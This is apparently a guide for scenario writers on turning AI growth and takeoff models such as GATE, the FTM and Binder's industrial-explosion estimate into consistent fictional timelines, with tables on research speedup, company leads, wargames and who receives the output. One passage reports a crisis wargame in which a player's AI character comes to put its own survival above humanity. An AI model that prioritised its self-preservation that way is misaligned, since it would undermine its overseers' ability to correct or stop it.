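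Delays can also change the order of events. In the FTM, AI adds $10 trillion a year to the economy well before it could overpower humanity. Davidson expects real-world delays to shorten this gap by many years, and possibly to reverse the order. A scenario could therefore include dangerously capable AI while most offices still look much as they do now.

GATE and the FTM both calculate GWP as if AI starts work as soon as it can, so a writer who delays its use must also slow GWP growth. Delays in AI research or chipmaking would change the run itself, because progress there speeds up later progress. Davidson expects those delays to be short, since this work doesn't involve dealing with customers and so faces fewer regulations and less distrust. The simplest approach is to leave research and chipmaking as they are in the run and delay everything else. The run will then probably still be slightly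 too fast, because a poorer economy has less to invest.

### Counting AI workers

In Davidson's example, a developer trains AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run 100 million copies. Dividing the 4 million researcher-years needed to double software quality by 100 million gives 0.04 years, or about 15 days. Davidson's figure of a month may be rounded up, but it would also follow if each copy were half as productive as a human researcher.

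The 4 million researcher-years are a rough guess. Davidson starts with 20,000 good researchers who double software quality every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years, and multiplies by 100 because ideas will be harder to find. At that level of difficulty, the same 20,000 people would need 200 years. The AI workforce is 5,000 times as large, but it finishes in 15 days only if 5,000 times as many researchers make 5,000 times as much progress. If they get in one another's way, it takes much longer:

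| Extra progress from doubling the number of researchers | Time to double software quality |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 days |
| 88% | 1 month |
| 62% | 6 months |
| 41% | 2.8 years |

The last row is close to the AI Futures Model's assumption about adding coders. A writer therefore can't tell from the number of copies alone whether the breakthrough comes in two weeks or nearly three years.

The number of copies also depends on how hard AGI was to train. If training took only 10²⁸ FLOP, the same calculation gives 10,000 copies, fewer than the human researchers Davidson starts with. This fits his warning that below this level there may be too few AIs to speed up research much. With his best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP, the calculation gives a trillion copies. His own figure is about 10 trillion, which is what the developer would get by using all of its training hardware instead of a tenth. A writer who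 makes AGI easy to train and then fills the story with billions of AI workers needs to explain where the extra chips came from.

A count of workers doesn't show how fast each one thinks. Forethought cites an estimate by Greenblatt in which AI goes from 30,000 researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times. The first group does as much thinking as 900,000 people, but a scene about it would be quite different, because each AI gets through a month of thought in a day and 30,000 workers are easier to coordinate than 900,000. GATE's "digital workers" are only units of output, so they don't correspond to a particular number of running programs.

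The real-world counterpart is the number of AIs that existing chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 report on how many AI agents could run on the chips shipped through 2027. A writer could start from such an estimate and use the model to project growth from there.

### Research speed and the companies' own measures

Research speed can mean the amount of research done in a year or the amount of progress that results. Because ideas get harder to find, "ten times as much research" doesn't mean ten years of progress every year.

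The time it takes software efficiency to double is easier to turn into events. In Davidson's ensemble, the median doubling time falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two to go, and 0.2 years (about ten weeks) with one to go. At that last rate, software becomes about three times as efficient during a four-month training run, so a company might have to decide whether to finish a run that is already out of date. This event suits a scenario because the pressure comes from the model and the writer only has to invent the company's response. For comparison, *GATE* cites studies in which the computation needed to reach a given level of accuracy halved about every 9 to 16 months.

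The share of AI research that AI does is another variable in these models, and in 2026 AI companies published several figures that a writer might use to set it:

- Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that its AI model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers only code, not deciding what to build or working out what an experiment means.
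- In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Claude may also help with work it doesn't lead, which the 26% leaves out.
- OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. This gives the writer a date but no percentage.

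The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work in its index. Even the successful cases may involve a lot of human help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

The choice of measure greatly changes the estimated speedup. In METR's simple model, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast when AI does a share f of it, so a share of 80% would make research five times as fast, while 26% would make it only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical pace would imply a share of 50%, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times would imply 23% to 67%. The comparison is loose, since progress can speed up for other reasons, such as more chips. Still,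 it suggests that the share of code is a poor measure of the share of research, and that a share between 26% and 50% is a more sensible starting value for late 2026.

Extending the trend is riskier still, because two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. If Claude's share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line puts it at 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points puts it at 92%. By METR's formula, research would then be going twice as fast on the straight line and about 13 times as fast on the S-shaped curve.

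A writer should therefore choose one measure, name it in the notes and use it throughout. Taking the 80% from May and the 26% from August would make automation appear to have fallen sharply over the summer. The companies' figures record what AI actually does, whereas the FTM's variable is what it could readily do. The two are probably fairly close inside an AI company, so this difference is less of a problem here than elsewhere.

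### Events within a year

GATE calculates one value a year for each variable. If training run size, automation and output all jump in 2031, you can't tell from the results which jumped first. In the equations, compute drives task automation, which drives output, so it makes sense to put the training run before the jump in output. Investment could come before or after either, because GATE's planner spends in anticipation.

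If a model gives only annual values, the month in which a curve crosses a threshold depends on how the writer interpolates between them. Suppose the largest training run grows from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP during 2031, and an important ability appears at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the run grows by the same number of FLOP every day, the ability appears in late March. If it grows by the same percentage every day, the ability appears in late June. The second method is usually better for quantities that grow exponentially, but the June date is still the writer's estimate.

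Yearly steps are a particular problem for fast takeoffs. In a tenth of the FTM runs that reach full automation by 2100, the takeoff lasts about 0.8 years or less, so it could fit between two rows of a yearly table. *GATE* notes that users can shorten the time step by rescaling the parameters. If the steps remain yearly, it is more honest to write "during 2031" than to name a month, unless the plot needs one.

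### A marked passage

The passage below covers three years of GATE's default run. "Output" marks what Epoch AI or its researchers reported from the model, "inference" marks what follows from the outputs and the model's assumptions, and "invention" marks everything else.

> **2025.** The world invests $25 trillion in AI (output). Much of this money would otherwise have gone into ordinary buildings and machines (output). In October, a road builder in Lyon goes bankrupt (invention) because banks prefer to lend to data centres (invention). **2026.** By November (invention), the largest training run is over 200 times as big as the largest at the start of 2025 (inference). Its developer releases a model called Harbour (invention), which can do work that no earlier AI could do (inference), starting with insurance claims (invention). **2027.** The world economy grows by 23% (output). In March, an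 insurer in Manila dismisses 4,000 claims handlers (invention), who all find other work immediately (inference).

The outputs for 2025 and 2027 come from Potlogea and Ho, except for the shift away from ordinary buildings and machines, which comes from Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE*. Potlogea and Ho's text has no figures for 2026, so that year contains no outputs. A writer could export the missing values from the web page and replace some of the inferences.

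At the start, AI can do about 10% of tasks, and this share doesn't rise until the largest training run has grown more than 200-fold. Even unlimited AI work on those tasks would raise output by at most 19%. A 23% rise without automating more tasks would require the stock of ordinary capital to grow by about 10% in a year, which is very unlikely when so much money is going into AI. The largest training run must therefore have grown more than 200-fold by some point in 2027. Dating this to November 2026 is a guess.

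The claims handlers find work immediately only because of GATE's default assumption that workers can move to any remaining task. If the writer switches on the no-reallocation add-on, none of them ever works again. Readers may mistake the claim that they find work immediately for a hopeful opinion about the labour market.

A writer can check whether a detail is invented by changing it and seeing whether the new version contradicts the run. The insurer could be in Madrid and the bankrupt company could make cement without changing anything in the run. The bankers' preference is also invented, even though it sounds like economics, because GATE has no banks or interest rates.

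The marks show where each statement came from, not whether to believe it. The dates are the least trustworthy part of a GATE run, so a writer using the passage in a scenario about the future might move it to 2031–2033. The amounts would still be model outputs, but the writer would have invented every year.

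## Describing a world with very fast economic growth

A growth rate of 30% a year is easier to picture as a doubling time. At a growth rate of g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The table also shows how much an economy grows during a five-year construction project and a child's 13 years at school.

| Growth a year | Output doubles in | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
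| 3% | 23 years | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12% | 6 years | 1.8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 23% | 3.3 years | 2.8-fold | 15-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 3.7-fold | 30-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | 32-fold | 8,000-fold |

If the economy grows 30% a year, a power station designed for today's demand and opened in five years will serve an economy nearly four times as large. Structures meant to last a century become a poor investment, because they are soon too small and their steel could have gone into machines that make more machines. Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* covers cheap, disposable infrastructure. A story could include a railway station made of panels that the builders expect to scrap in six years.

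### The last ten years before full automation

Growth in the FTM speeds up gradually at first. Converting Davidson's median doubling times for GWP into yearly growth rates gives this path:

| Years before full automation | GWP doubles in | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

If you join these points with a smooth curve, the economy grows by about 30% in the first five years, 64% in the next three and 77% in the year after that. Annual growth doesn't pass East Asia's twentieth-century peak of about 12% until about four years before full automation, so for roughly the first half of the decade people would see strong but not unprecedented growth. The curve is only a rough guide, since each median may come from a different run.

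Davidson warns that these rates are too high because the FTM leaves out delays in using AI. His warning matters most in the last two years. A year of 170% growth would require businesses to reorganise several times before their staff had learned the first new system.

### Which goods multiply

GWP is a single total, so a writer can't tell from it whether the extra output consists of films, houses or drones. The GATE model can't show this either. *GATE* lists the model's limitations, which include treating demand simply and ignoring differences in taste and the choice between work and leisure.

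Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would raise GDP about sixfold with no additional machines or buildings. Software, designs and advice would probably become plentiful first. After that, the economy would need more physical equipment to keep growing.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly industry could produce that equipment. He assumes that AI able to do all cognitive work can also control robots. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. If factories can also make the robots that work in them, these figures determine the whole system's maximum growth rate. Binder finds that output could double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays, even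 without new technology.

A simpler calculation shows why the rate is so high. Suppose a set of machines produces enough each year, after repairs, to build a second set. If the owners reinvest everything, the number of machines doubles in a year. If they reinvest half, the number grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months. Binder gives the same doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them.

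Binder also models the transition, starting from today's economy and assuming AGI has just arrived. Investors compete for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive at first, and more people may take factory jobs. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, equivalent to 19% a year, and doubles again in another two. Total production also takes several years to double. This model is much more useful to a writer than a single growth rate because it gives the order of events and includes a period when the boom makes ordinary goods harder to afford.

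### What stays scarce

Human attention stays scarce if people still want certain services from other humans. Binder gives babysitting and singing as examples, and expects these services to become expensive compared with manufactured goods. A family in such a world might own three household robots and still struggle to pay for a babysitter.

Binder is less worried about raw materials. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth slightly. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, but at today's production costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

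A shortage of one small component can limit production more than a shortage of a mineral. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* identifies high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, as the main shortage. Existing supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, but output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. A scenario with a million new humanoids a year should therefore have companies building gearbox factories a few years earlier.

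Land is harder to judge. The world has plenty of desert, but a robot factory may need a particular site near a port and a power line, along with permission to build there. GATE lets users add land as a fixed input, but it can't represent a planning dispute. If land had an exponent of 0.05 in GATE's output formula, multiplying everything else by a thousand would still raise output about 700-fold, whereas a shortage of permits could limit output much more.

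### How much people consume

Consumption can fall even in a year of explosive growth. If output rises from 100 to 130 while investment rises from 25% to 50% of output, consumption falls from 75 to 65, a drop of 13%. GATE's default run starts with 24% of gross world product going to AI alone, so a writer who uses it has to decide whose consumption, or which other investments, were cut to fund that.

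Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output because their competitors will. He calculates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes almost nine years at 30% growth, and a little over three if output doubles every year. Reaching that standard of living takes longer if most of the new output is factories.

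### Whether GDP would capture the change

Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on human services. Over some years, goods become a thousand times as plentiful and their price falls to a thousandth of what it was, while the quantity and price of services stay the same. This change counts as 500-fold growth in output at the old prices but only a doubling at the new ones. The formula behind America's official GDP figures takes the geometric mean of two such results, which gives 32-fold growth.

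Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices that any conversion relies on. He measures physical output, which he also considers a better guide to military power and material abundance. A scenario writer could also report physical quantities, such as homes, robots and kilowatt-hours. If a minister in the story announces growth of 30%, the writer should know which prices the statisticians used to calculate it.

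### Worlds that writers have built from growth

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. Hanson uses supply and demand to argue that when employers can copy workers cheaply, wages fall close to the cost of running another copy. He infers from earlier growth eras that the economy might double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year. He also describes the ems' cities, work and social life in great detail. The growth argument explains why there are so many ems and why they work so much, but it supports his claims about their manners much less.

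In L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, the important growth is in robots. The American economy grows by only 5% a year in 2031 and 2032, although AI is already far better than people at mathematics and programming. AI is still only about as good as people at long tasks with no clear measure of success, so humans still make the real strategic decisions. This is the kind of bottleneck that growth economists describe. One reader asked why AI companies would not have solved it by then, which is a fair question about any story that depends on a bottleneck.

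Robots then take over physical work. Companies ship about 40 million humanoids in 2033, which do the work of 80 million people because they can work longer hours. Total robot labour is equivalent to about 1 billion workers in 2035 and 3 billion in 2036, when resource shortages slow growth. It then reaches 4.5 trillion in 2040. Between 2035 and 2040 it doubles about every five months.

The world's factory output is worth more than 1,000 times as much in 2040 as in 2025. That seems modest, given that robot labour grows 4,500-fold in the last five of those years alone. Falling prices could explain the difference, or many of the robots might be mining and building instead of manufacturing. The robot numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because shipments for 2033 to 2035 add up to 1.4 billion workers' worth, more than the total for 2035. A writer can avoid this by keeping yearly production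 and stock in separate columns.

In the theory behind this part of the story, robots help to make more robots until energy, land or materials run short. L Rudolf L adds the reasons for the build-up and decides who benefits from it. In 2034 the Chinese government tells citizens to accept stagnant living standards, at about $37,000 per person in 2025 dollars, while it puts resources into robots. By 2040, most manufacturing serves rivalry between states, competition among elites or projects that hardly involve humans. These choices show readers the growth without implying that everyone gets a thousand times richer.

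Some readers thought the story was too slow. One expected that within a year or two the robot economy would be growing as fast as grass, which can double in a week or less. An economy that doubled every week would be about a thousand times as large after ten weeks, so the writer would have to tell the story day by day.

### The dispute over explosive growth

The main argument for explosive growth starts from the fact that people can build computers and robots much faster than they can raise children. As Potlogea and Ho explain, a workforce that grows through investment lets the economy benefit from increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. Even with constant returns, AI workers might multiply quickly enough for explosive growth. In a 2023 review of the argument, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace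 human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gets much slower growth from a model with a similar feedback loop. It treats tasks as "weak links", meaning that a shortage of one task limits total output, however plentiful the others become. It sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, equivalent to a rho of about −2.3, which makes bottlenecks much stronger than under GATE's default rho of −0.65.

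They base the model on American history. To estimate when machines took over each task, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic". By this estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. (GATE's starting share of 10% is for AI alone, so it isn't comparable to these figures.) If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

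Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth didn't accelerate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No economy can have infinite income, so a writer would have to stop using the model before that point.

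These numbers are preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100. Anyone basing a scenario on the paper should record which version they used.

Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, but the speed of automation seems to matter at least as much. At the start of Jones and Tonetti's private business simulation, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At a constant 1.7%, reducing the human share from 19% to 5% would take almost 80 years, and at the computer industry's 4% it would take 33, though the pace increases over time in the simulations. In the FTM's best-guess run, by contrast, AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in five years.

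In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income stays steady, explosive growth of 30% a year in income per person requires machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical pace. The equations also hold investment at 20% of GDP, which rules out the kind of investment boom that drives growth in GATE and in Binder's calculation.

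Binder's answer to weak links is that workers displaced by machines can move to the tasks machines can't do. If humans still have to do one task in 20, they can all concentrate on it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. This holds even if no task can substitute for another. But it assumes that everyone can learn the remaining work. If that work is surgery, for example, qualified workers will run short much sooner.

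Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, the speakers take a position in between, projecting 10% growth by 2035, and joke that AI people will call them insane for projecting so little. One of them admits that "my forecasting fails" by 2040.

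The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. By Jones and Tonetti's account, he calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger than it would otherwise be under Acemoglu's estimate, and about 7% larger under theirs. Binder objects that such a low estimate, which he attributes to an unnamed Nobel laureate, essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. That is a serious weakness in a forecast for a decade of rapid AI progress, though better AI alone doesn't guarantee that businesses will use it quickly.

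Each position leads to a different story:

| Position | Growth | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Economy about 1% larger after ten years | AI changes particular firms and jobs, but national statistics hardly move |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 | People live with capable AI for decades while growth looks ordinary |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | About 6% in 2030 and 10% in 2040 | A long boom makes children far richer than their parents, and scarce human skills still matter |
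| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | The boom and the transformation both happen within one career |
| Binder | Output doubles yearly once machines do all physical work | Factories and power stations dominate, and a two-year lead means four times the production |

A world with slow growth can still be dangerous and eventful. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Growth accelerates only after machines take over nearly all the weak links, but an attacker may need to break only one. A scenario based on his view could include someone using AI to hack the financial system in a year when the economy grows by 2%.

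## Adding companies, governments and rivalry

Neither GATE nor the FTM models individual companies, governments or the rivalry between them. GATE has a single planner acting for one imaginary household that represents everyone on Earth. According to *GATE*, Epoch AI chose this arrangement to avoid guessing how the market for AI will be organised. Even without competition, about a quarter of the world's output goes into AI in GATE's default run. The FTM also treats the world as one economy, which "wakes up" to AI all at once.

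A company might build a data centre because its competitor is building one, or hold back a finished AI to keep an advantage. GATE's planner has no competitors, so competition could make actual investment higher or lower than in a GATE run. Epoch AI has left versions with competing companies to later work.

Because GATE has no prices, a writer who makes chips three times as expensive has invented the change. It is possible to estimate a rough interest rate, though. In the standard growth model that GATE builds on, households are willing to save the right amount when:

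interest rate = discount rate + η × growth of consumption per person

With GATE's defaults of 5% and 1.45, the formula gives an interest rate of 19.5% above inflation when consumption grows by 10% a year. A writer could base a scene about mortgages on that rate, though the scene would be an inference. But the formula gives about 8% even when consumption grows by only 2%, which is far more than most governments pay to borrow, so the predicted rise in interest rates is more believable than their predicted level.

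The AI Futures Model includes a leading company, but other firms can affect a run only through numbers the modellers set in advance, such as how much computing power the leader buys. The leader is also something of a composite, because the original version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend, which combines record-holding systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Dividing the computing power

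The simplest way to add companies and governments to a compute-based model is to divide the world's AI chips among them. Suppose four American companies each own 15% of the chips, for a total of 60%, and a Chinese national project owns another 15%. Although America has four times as many chips as China, each company has only as many as the Chinese project. If the American government merged the four companies, their joint project would immediately have a fourfold lead, provided it could use chips in distant data centres for the same training run.

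Dividing the chips also slows the leader down. GATE puts all of the world's training computation into one run, so a company with 15% of it has 0.8 OOMs less than the planner. On the sloping part of GATE's automation curve, this lowers the share of tasks the company's AI can do by about 12 percentage points. A writer who gives the company the planner's date for 50% automation is in effect assuming it has nearly seven times the chips it owns.

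Dividing research between companies matters less, at least in GATE's equations. If two companies each have half the research budget and share nothing, each progresses about 9% more slowly than a single combined laboratory would, at the default exponent of 0.14. A company with a quarter of the budget progresses about 18% more slowly. These figures apply at the start, when all the companies' technology is equally good.

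A writer can run the AI Futures Model once for the leader and again for a rival with less computing power and fewer staff. GATE and the FTM calculate investment from a whole world economy, so running either separately for each company makes little sense. It is easier to take the leader's effective compute from a single run and subtract a gap for each rival.

### How long a lead lasts

A rival with a quarter of the leader's effective compute is 0.6 OOMs behind (log₁₀ 4). If its effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, the rival needs 1.2 years to reach the leader's present level. At five OOMs a year, it needs about six weeks.

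| Rival's effective compute | Gap | Lead at 0.5 OOMs a year | Lead at 5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 0.3 OOMs | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| A quarter | 0.6 OOMs | 14 months | 6 weeks |
| A tenth | 1 OOM | 2 years | 10 weeks |

The gap in capability is the same at both speeds, but the scenario's events have to change. A company with a 14-month lead could stop for a year to investigate a worrying test result and still be ahead, whereas a two-month pause would put it behind if its lead were six weeks. A treaty that takes six months to negotiate could be finished within the early 14-month lead but not the later six-week one. The shorter lead affects AI researchers less than diplomats, because six weeks at the fast rate contain as much AI progress as 14 months at the slow rate.

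All of this assumes that the rival speeds up when the leader does. That is plausible if the leader sells its AI to everyone, including the rival's engineers, or if ideas leak quickly. But if the leader speeds up because of an AI it keeps to itself, the rival has to build an equally good one before it can speed up too. The table starts with a gap of 0.6 OOMs, then has the leader jump from 0.5 to 5 OOMs a year.

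| What the rival does | Gap after three months | Rival's time to reach the leader's level at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up equally | 0.6 OOMs | 6 weeks |
| Speeds up to 2.5 OOMs a year | 1.2 OOMs | 6 months |
| Stays at 0.5 until its own AI is good enough, then speeds up to 5 | 1.7 OOMs | 14 months |

In the last row, the two companies go through the same history 14 months apart, so the leader is six OOMs ahead by the time the rival starts to accelerate. The first row suits a story about a close race in which nobody dares to stop, while the last suits one about a single company with more power than any government. A writer therefore needs to decide how progress spreads before choosing the kind of race.

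A rival that steals the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, has the same AI that day. But if it has only a quarter as many chips as the leader, it can run only a quarter as many copies, so the gap may open again.

Writers often set the leading company's lead directly, as a number of months. *AI 2027* has a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, with rivals three to nine months behind. If effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, those rivals would have roughly 40% to 75% of OpenBrain's effective compute. At five OOMs a year, they would have 0.02% to 6%.

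Kokotajlo has since asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. The typical answer was about three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead, or about a month, for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, especially when people can see how others vote, but a month is a reasonable default for a voluntary slowdown. Writers who have a company wait for a year should explain why it does.

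### Letting people make the decisions

A model run can supply each side's strength, but someone still has to decide what each side's leaders do. The writer can invent these decisions alone or ask a group of people to play the leaders, with a set of rules fixing what AI can do.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of this kind called *Intelligence Rising*. Players form four teams, two for countries and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its AI research effort. A "technology tree" fixes which advances depend on which others. The teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's, then a facilitator works out the combined results. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and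 cyber power. The limit of two actions is a good idea to borrow, because a real president can't give full attention to a trade war, a cyberattack and a treaty in the same month.

The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between the teams were destabilising, and company interests were hard to reconcile with national ones. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but kept finding them fragile. Cybersecurity was often critical, and an unexpected crisis could completely change the direction of a game.

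The AI Futures Project's exercise is closer to a simulated run. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, describes it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. AI abilities advance at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and each half-hour round covers a few months. Dice determined the values of Adler's character, which ended up putting its own survival above doing right by humanity. The other players, including one as the US president and one representing the whole AI safety community, chose their own actions.

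The exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. The AI Futures Project picked this point because it considers later events much harder to predict. According to its *About Us* page, the project has run more than 30 four-hour iterations, each with 8 to 14 people. Most end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war.

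These results are much better evidence about the games than about the world. Superintelligence is the usual ending partly because the organisers set the pace of AI progress, so it arrives unless the players stop it. A game that opens with stolen weights is also very likely to involve more hacking. If "a few" means that war occurred in three games out of 30, the true rate among players, who know that nobody will die, could be anywhere from about 2% to 27% through chance alone.

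The exercises and the scenario aren't independent either. More than a dozen early exercises informed *AI 2027*, which now supplies the starting point and the pace for later ones, so a new game that resembles the scenario adds little support for it. *Intelligence Rising* has a different weakness. Its findings come from a structured interview with its three senior facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They made the game mainly for teaching, and one of its aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

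Results that recur in games by different designers deserve more weight. The research organisation RAND ran six sessions in which players acted as senior American officials. In the scenario, China had a new AI that was closing the security holes American spies relied on, and then cyberattacks hit the American economy. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of the exercise, reports that many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system before they lost the chance. They also had little idea how capable the system was, or whether China was behind the attacks. The danger of racing appears in this game as well, although its designers also began with a crisis.

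The players' ignorance is useful to a writer, who can read the exact gap from the run while the characters can't. Suppose the true gap is 0.6 OOMs and each government's estimate could be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. At 0.5 OOMs a year, the leader's officials might believe their lead is anything from ten weeks to more than two years. An attack that looks senseless given the true gap could be reasonable for someone who believes the lead is only ten weeks.

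A writer can run a small exercise with the chosen model run as its rules. Before each round, the facilitator tells each team its own effective compute and gives it an uncertain estimate of everyone else's. Rounds should get shorter as progress speeds up, because at five orders of magnitude a year, effective compute would grow about 18-fold in a three-month round. The facilitator also has to update the run after the players act. For example, if an attack destroys 80 of the world's 100 units of chips while factories make five units a month, one month's production rises from 5% of the stock to 25%, and whoever controls the factories matters much more.

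### Who receives the output

GWP doesn't show who owns what, as the earlier example of AI doing unlimited work on 30% of tasks illustrates. The example starts with 100 workers and an output of 100, of which workers receive 65 and owners of capital 35, as in GATE's output formula. In the middle two rows, workers earn what an extra worker would add to output, and using AI costs almost nothing. In the last row, one company owns all the AI and can charge every customer the full benefit of using it.

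| | Output | Wages | Other capital owners | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 65, among 100 workers | 35 | 0 |
| Workers move to other tasks | 180 | 117, among 100 workers | 63 | 0 |
| Workers can't move | 143 | 93, among 70 workers | 50 | 0 |
| Workers move, one company takes the gain | 180 | 65, among 100 workers | 35 | 80 |

The second and fourth rows have the same output, but in one every worker gets an 80% rise and in the other nobody gets anything. In the third, 70 people earn twice as much as before while 30 earn nothing. GATE alone doesn't produce any of these outcomes, so the writer has to add an assumption about how people are paid and who owns the AI.

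Estimating unemployment requires another assumption because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, neither of GATE's options for displaced workers accounts for retraining, searching for a job or moving to another city. A simple method is to multiply the share of workers who lose their jobs each year by the average number of years they take to find new ones. If 5% lose their jobs each year and take two years to find new ones, unemployment rises by about ten percentage points. The writer can then ask whether two years is realistic when AI keeps taking over more tasks.

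RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 other games about the economic effects of AGI, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that people could lose their jobs much faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They also worried about a few AI companies becoming as powerful as governments, and about income tax revenue falling just as the need for public spending rose. In the last row of the table, wages fall from 65% of output to 36%, so a tax on wages alone would raise no more money even though the economy is 80% larger. The games don't show how likely any of this is, but they suggest which questions readers will expect a story to answer.

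*AI 2040* is explicit about ownership. By 2035, AI does about 85% of all work, and the American government uses revenue from AI and robots to pay each person a "Citizen's Dividend" of around $1 million a year, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. For roughly 340 million Americans, that is $340 trillion a year, about 11 times the country's entire output in 2025. Even if the government could collect everything the economy produced, output would first have to double three or four times. The scenario's economy grows by about 100% a year by 2035, so the payment is possible if growth gets that fast a few years earlier. Whether a government would share the money is a political judgement that can't be derived from a growth rate.

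## Adding regulation, pauses and public backlash

None of the three main models produces a ban by itself, so a writer has to impose one from outside or add a rule that generates it. Davidson's forecast allows for ordinary testing before release but excludes any "unusually large effort to slow down", such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of caution. A writer who adds a two-year ban to the plot without changing the model's curves will misdate later events, because AI that arrives later also starts speeding up research later.

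### Restrictions the models allow

In *GATE*, Epoch AI suggests three policies for users to try: a cap on large training runs, a tax on hardware, and the research wedge, which can represent a tax on AI research or a subsidy for it. It leaves laws against automating particular occupations to later versions.

On the sloping part of GATE's automation curve, each extra OOM of effective compute automates about 15% of tasks, so capping effective compute two OOMs up the slope would hold automation at about 40%. But a real law would probably limit physical computation, because inspectors can measure it, and software would keep improving. At GATE's starting rate of 70% a year, software progress would add 0.23 OOMs of effective compute each year, enough to automate another three or four percentage points of tasks. Developers could also run their AI for longer when people use it, which in GATE can replace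 up to 2.5 OOMs of training.

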